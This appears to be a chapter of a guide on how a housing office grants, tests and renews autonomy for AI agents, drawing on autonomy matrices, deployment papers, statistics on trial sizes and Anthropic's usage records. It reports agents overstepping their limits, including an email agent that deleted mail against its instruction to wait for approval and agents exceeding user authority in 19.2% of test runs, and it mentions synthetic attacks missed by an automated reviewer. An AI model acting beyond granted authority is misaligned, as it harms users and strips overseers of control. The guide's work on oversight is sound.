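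This reply depends on the limits being right, and the people who set them can only plan for actions they have thought of. The gym assistant and the Medicare agent both got results in ways that nobody had meant to allow. An office can also improve slow or careless review, so poor oversight does not by itself justify removing it.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. A repairs agent with a spending cap, a restricted booking tool and a person on duty still has a good deal of human oversight, even though nobody approves each visit. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much stronger against an agent that has broad powers and that nobody monitors. AWS, which sells a platform for building agents, also expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future, however well an agent performs, because some actions would have unacceptable consequences.

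Ending a tenancy is a good candidate for such a limit. It is rarely too urgent to wait for a caseworker, and a cap gives little protection when a single mistake can leave a family without a home. The office can reasonably let the agent send plumbers at night, but not end tenancies at any hour.

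## How to decide when to raise or lower autonomy

The housing office's agent is allowed to send a plumber at night but not to end a tenancy, so the office has to set the agent's autonomy separately for each kind of action. The office can have a named person grant each permission, based on recorded evidence and until a fixed date.

### A permission with an owner and an expiry date

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table for recording such permissions. Lenny Zeltser wrote it for security teams but suggests it for other work too, such as paying invoices. Each row covers one workflow, and the team sets a separate level for each of five classes of action: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. The levels are:

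- *Manual*: a person does all the work.
- *Advisory*: the AI recommends or drafts, and a person acts.
- *Supervised*: the AI acts once a person has approved the specific action.
- *Conditional*: the AI acts alone within set limits, and people handle the exceptions.
- *Independent*: the AI acts alone, and people audit its actions afterwards.

Two illustrative rows for the housing office, turned on their side, could look like this.

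| | Repair bookings | Tenancy endings |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of action | Write and Spend | Write and Send |
| Level | Conditional, up to £200 a visit | Supervised |
| Accountable person | Repairs manager | Tenancy manager |
| Where people step in | Staff can cancel routine bookings until the next morning | A caseworker approves each ending |
| Remaining risk | A tenant waits at home for a visit nobody needed | The caseworker misses the word "may" |
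| Grounds for a lower level | Two serious errors in 1,000 bookings | One wrongful ending |
| Expiry | Six months | Three months |

Zeltser counts a change as a Write if the AI can reverse it in the same system with its existing permissions, and otherwise as a Delete. Entering a June end date is therefore a Write, because the agent could restore the old date, but it could not get the flat back once another family had it. The office should therefore choose the level based on the possible harm, not on whether the change is classed as a Write or a Delete.

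If nobody renews a row by its expiry date, any level above Supervised drops to Supervised. The work continues, but a person must approve each action, which gives the owner a reason to renew or withdraw the grant quickly. But if the housing office's grants for all 950 reversible actions lapsed on the same day, approvals at 30 seconds each would take almost eight hours, and tired caseworkers would probably approve whatever came up. The office could stagger the expiry dates, or let a lapsed grant cover fewer actions a day.

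### What a system can do and what an organisation will answer for

An employee may be able to negotiate a contract without the authority to sign it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to AI at ExxonMobil, where they work. An *Autonomous Capability Level*, from C1 to C5, describes what a system can technically do. An *Allowed Autonomy Level*, from A1 to A5, describes how much independence the organisation permits. The independence permitted should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

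At A1, a person calls on the system for single tasks. At A2, it gives advice that people carry out. At A3, it works under supervision, and each action must be approved, be reversible or have some other limit on the damage it can do. At A4, people set goals and limits but do not supervise the steps. At A5, people set only policies, and the system decides within them.

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they could allow. They then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, how reversible it would be and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

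The paper describes two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue that goal without step-by-step supervision (C4), but the company limits it to A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It can carry out tasks (C3) but may only advise (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the part is down a well. The company can move the data system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability.

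This separation is useful because a more capable model does not automatically get more freedom. But A3 covers both a system that waits for approval and one that acts alone on reversible work. In a summary for SANS, a security training organisation, Zeltser calls the step from Supervised to Conditional the biggest jump in authority, because the AI then acts without approval for the first time. Under the ExxonMobil scheme, the housing office could make that jump without changing its recorded level.

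Zheng and colleagues also argue that an engineer can catch a flawed recommendation from the field-report system, but they say nobody can check its output against an independent record. The system's safety therefore depends on how often engineers notice mistakes. The paper leaves lessons from wider use to future work.

### Four stages, from parallel running to wider use

The housing office can collect its evidence in four stages, separately for each kind of action. The table uses routine repair bookings.

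| Stage | What happens | What the office measures |
|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel | Staff handle every letter, and the system proposes bookings that they do not see | Serious and minor errors by the system and by staff, on the same letters |
| Act with approval | The system books a visit once a caseworker agrees | Errors before correction, the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch, and time per approval |
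| Act alone on a small share | The system books visits for 5% of repair letters | Errors, the time until someone notices them, whether cancellation works, and attempts that the limits block |
| Widen | The share rises to 25%, then to all repair letters | The same, plus complaints, backlogs and how often the system reaches its caps |

During the parallel run, a second person should settle disagreements between staff and the system without knowing which proposal came from which. That person should also check some cases where staff and the system agreed, because both may be wrong.

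In the approval stage, a good result shows only how well the system and the caseworkers perform together. Suppose caseworkers correctly reject 6 of 1,000 bookings but catch only 20% of planted errors. The system has probably made about 30 errors. If the office removed the caseworkers from the process because six seemed low, it would lose the limited protection they provide.

If the office receives 800 routine repair letters a day, a 5% share is 40 bookings, all of which staff could cancel in 40 minutes. The office's software should pick the 40 letters at random, because results from letters the model had judged easy would not apply to the rest.

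An agent that works well on a small volume of data can fail on a larger one. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes such a failure involving Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her email agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. In February 2026 she connected it to her real, much larger inbox and told it to suggest deletions but wait for her approval. It started deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. The agent had apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. An office should therefore test the off switch at each new volume and enforce approval through permissions rather than an instruction.

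The same article reports on an October 2026 paper in which AI agents exceeded their users' authority in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in ordinary office work may be very different, but the result is a good reason to count blocked attempts to do so, which cause no harm and so don't show up in error counts.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Before a trial starts, the office should define a serious failure and decide what rate it could accept. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

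*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Trials with no serious failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 95 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 every 10 days |

Three hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out 10 serious failures a day. In the earlier cost example, the tool turned one letter in 1,000 into a false notice to leave. It would get through a 300-letter trial without a false notice 74% of the time, and a 3,000-letter trial 5% of the time.

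At 40 repair bookings a day, 3,000 trials take 75 working days. If the agent proposes only four tenancy endings a day, the same number of trials takes 750 working days, or about three years, and the supplier will probably have replaced the model by then. The office therefore has no practical way to show that the agent can safely end tenancies alone.

Zeltser gives examples in which "a clean quarter" justifies giving an agent more autonomy, but sets no minimum number of actions. One example is an agent that disconnects computers that may be under attack. If it disconnected 30 in the quarter, all correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 10%. A grant of autonomy should state how many checked actions it requires as well as how long the trial lasts.

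The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but 60 letters about the same burst pipe test much the same thing. It also assumes that the checker notices every serious failure. If she notices only 20%, the bound after 300 trials with no noticed failures is 5%, or 50 letters a day. The office also cannot keep testing new versions until one passes. If it tested ten versions that each failed 1% of the time, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one completed 300 trials without a failure. A plan that allows for one failure is more realistic, but it needs about 4,700 trials to reach the 0.1% bound.

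### When a good record no longer applies

A new model may fail on letters that the old one handled correctly, even if it is better on average. Anthropic saw this when the safety company Apollo Research tested the automated reviewer in Claude Code with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, a separate test set showed that it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. When the housing office reruns its test letters after an update, it should therefore check for new failures even if the total has improved.

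Akka, a software company, warns that a parallel run covers only the material that arrives during that period, so a new document format or a phrase that used to be rare can lower performance later. It recommends grading the system's live work and going back to the previous model if the score falls. At the housing office, a new rent-support form could lower performance as soon as it comes into use.

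Three thousand ordinary letters may contain no planted instructions, in which case a clean result doesn't show how the system would handle a letter that an adversary chose to send. For systems that read untrusted material, Zeltser recommends keeping costly or irreversible actions at Supervised or lower, or tightening the limits on what the system can reach, change or spend.

### What Anthropic's usage records show

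Many people give AI agents more autonomy without any formal trial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public programming interface. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

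Anthropic considers experienced users' more frequent interruptions a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that these users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but users still left about nine turns in ten uninterrupted. The users had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

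Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. On the simplest tasks, 87% of calls had human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Many agents may do irreversible things even though the share of irreversible calls is low. If a housing agent searches 20 records and then sends one letter, under 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every run ends with a letter that nobody can take back. Jobs with many calls also carry more weight in the sample, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it.

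Anthropic's records have other gaps. The company could not link separate calls into complete sessions, reliably distinguish tests from real work, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later. Its model Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as involving a human when they did not, so the true share with human involvement may be lower. Above all, the records show how much autonomy people gave, but not whether the results justified it.

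More recent figures suggest users have continued to loosen their controls. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. It then made automated review the default, so later figures will partly reflect the company's choice. A newer Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but it is mainly about whether people without coding experience can direct an agent.

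Organisations seem more cautious than individual users. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals, which found that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among surveyed organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live systems after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. This figure combines practice with plans, and such a large drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

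### Three ways to record and renew a grant

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a continuously updated record for one system in one workflow. The profile covers the system's purpose, context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring and approvals. One person owns the deployment and another accepts the risk. "Promotion gates" specify what evidence the system needs before it gets more authority, and a retirement procedure ensures that somebody revokes its access and takes over its tasks.

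The profile also has a useful rule for chains of agents. When one agent calls another, the second may use only permissions that both hold, so a summariser without mail access could not get a reply agent to send a letter. In the housing office's chain, however, the reply agent starts when a note appears in a tenant's file, so the rule would work there only if the office treated the note as a call from the summariser.

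Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit organisation, certify an agent's level of autonomy. The developer would give the body the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. After running its own tests, the body would issue an "autonomy certificate". The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or environment changed.

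One proposed way to find an agent's level is to let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then give it increasing human help until it reaches a chosen success rate. This could help buyers compare products, but a success rate doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone might wrongly end tenancies in the other 5%. Even if an agent had a certificate, the housing office would still have to decide what it is willing to answer for.

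| | World Economic Forum | Zeltser | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grant covers | One system in one workflow | Each class of action in a workflow | One agent with a given model, tools and environment |
| Who decides | Deployment owner and risk owner | Accountable person | Outside body |
| What reopens it | Scheduled reviews and listed changes | Expiry date and listed events | Technical or environmental changes |
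| Practical basis | Workshops and interviews | Comments from security specialists, with invented examples | A proposal |

None of the three documents reports a trial of its scheme. The ExxonMobil paper comes closest, describing two deployed systems and a risk-review process the company had already used for two years. Zeltser borrows expiry dates and gradual promotion, both much older ideas, from security exceptions and the training of hospital doctors. Zeltser's table would suit a small housing office best, because it can start with two or three rows and lowers autonomy automatically when a grant expires. The office could add the Forum's separate risk owner, so that the manager who benefits from faster work is not the only person deciding whether it is safe.

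### What should reopen the decision

Some events mean that the office must classify the system again, while others justify lowering its autonomy at once.

| Event | Housing office example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The supplier adds a "send letter" function | Block the function until someone has reviewed it |
| Wider data | The summariser can search every tenant's file | Restore the old limit and check for outbound channels |
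| New audience | Summaries go to tenants or to another program | Classify the whole chain again |
| Model change | The supplier replaces the model | Return to approval and rerun the old test letters |
| Incident | The agent books repairs at the wrong homes | Stop that kind of action and find the cause |
| Falling review quality | Caseworkers catch 30% of planted errors, down from 70% | Send them fewer requests, or remove the permission |

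If sending fewer requests does not make the reviews effective again, the office should return the system to drafting or stop using it for that task.

The office should need less evidence to lower autonomy than to raise it. Two wrong bookings in a week may be bad luck, but lowering autonomy needlessly only uses some staff time and causes delay, whereas raising it by mistake could lead to a tenant losing her home. A decision to change autonomy has no effect until someone changes the system's permissions. Zeltser therefore recommends measuring how long that change takes after each event, and regularly comparing a sample of the recorded grants with the actual settings.

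### How small updates can turn a summariser into an agent

A supplier could turn the housing office's summariser into the unattended agent within a year, as in this invented series of updates.

| Update | What changes | What the tool has become |
|---|---|---|
| January: summaries are ready each morning | A schedule starts the tool | A summariser that runs unattended |
| March: summaries appear in the tenant's file | It can write to records | No longer read-only |
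| May: each summary comes with a suggested reply | It proposes what to do | A drafter |
| July: caseworkers can send replies with one click | It can send letters after approval | An approved sender |
| September: routine replies go out automatically | Approval is off by default for some letters | An unattended agent |

A reviewer should compare an update with the version the office originally approved. If the reviewer compares each update only with the previous version, it will look like a minor convenience, and a product that the office's records still list as a summariser could accept a notice that no tenant gave.

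Suppliers sometimes change how much their products can do without approval. After making automated review the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps in October 2026. Team customers whose administrators had already set a default for Claude Code kept that default. The housing office should likewise choose its own settings instead of accepting the supplier's. The summariser's read-only account would also block the March and July features until someone requested new permissions, and the office could reclassify the tool before granting them.
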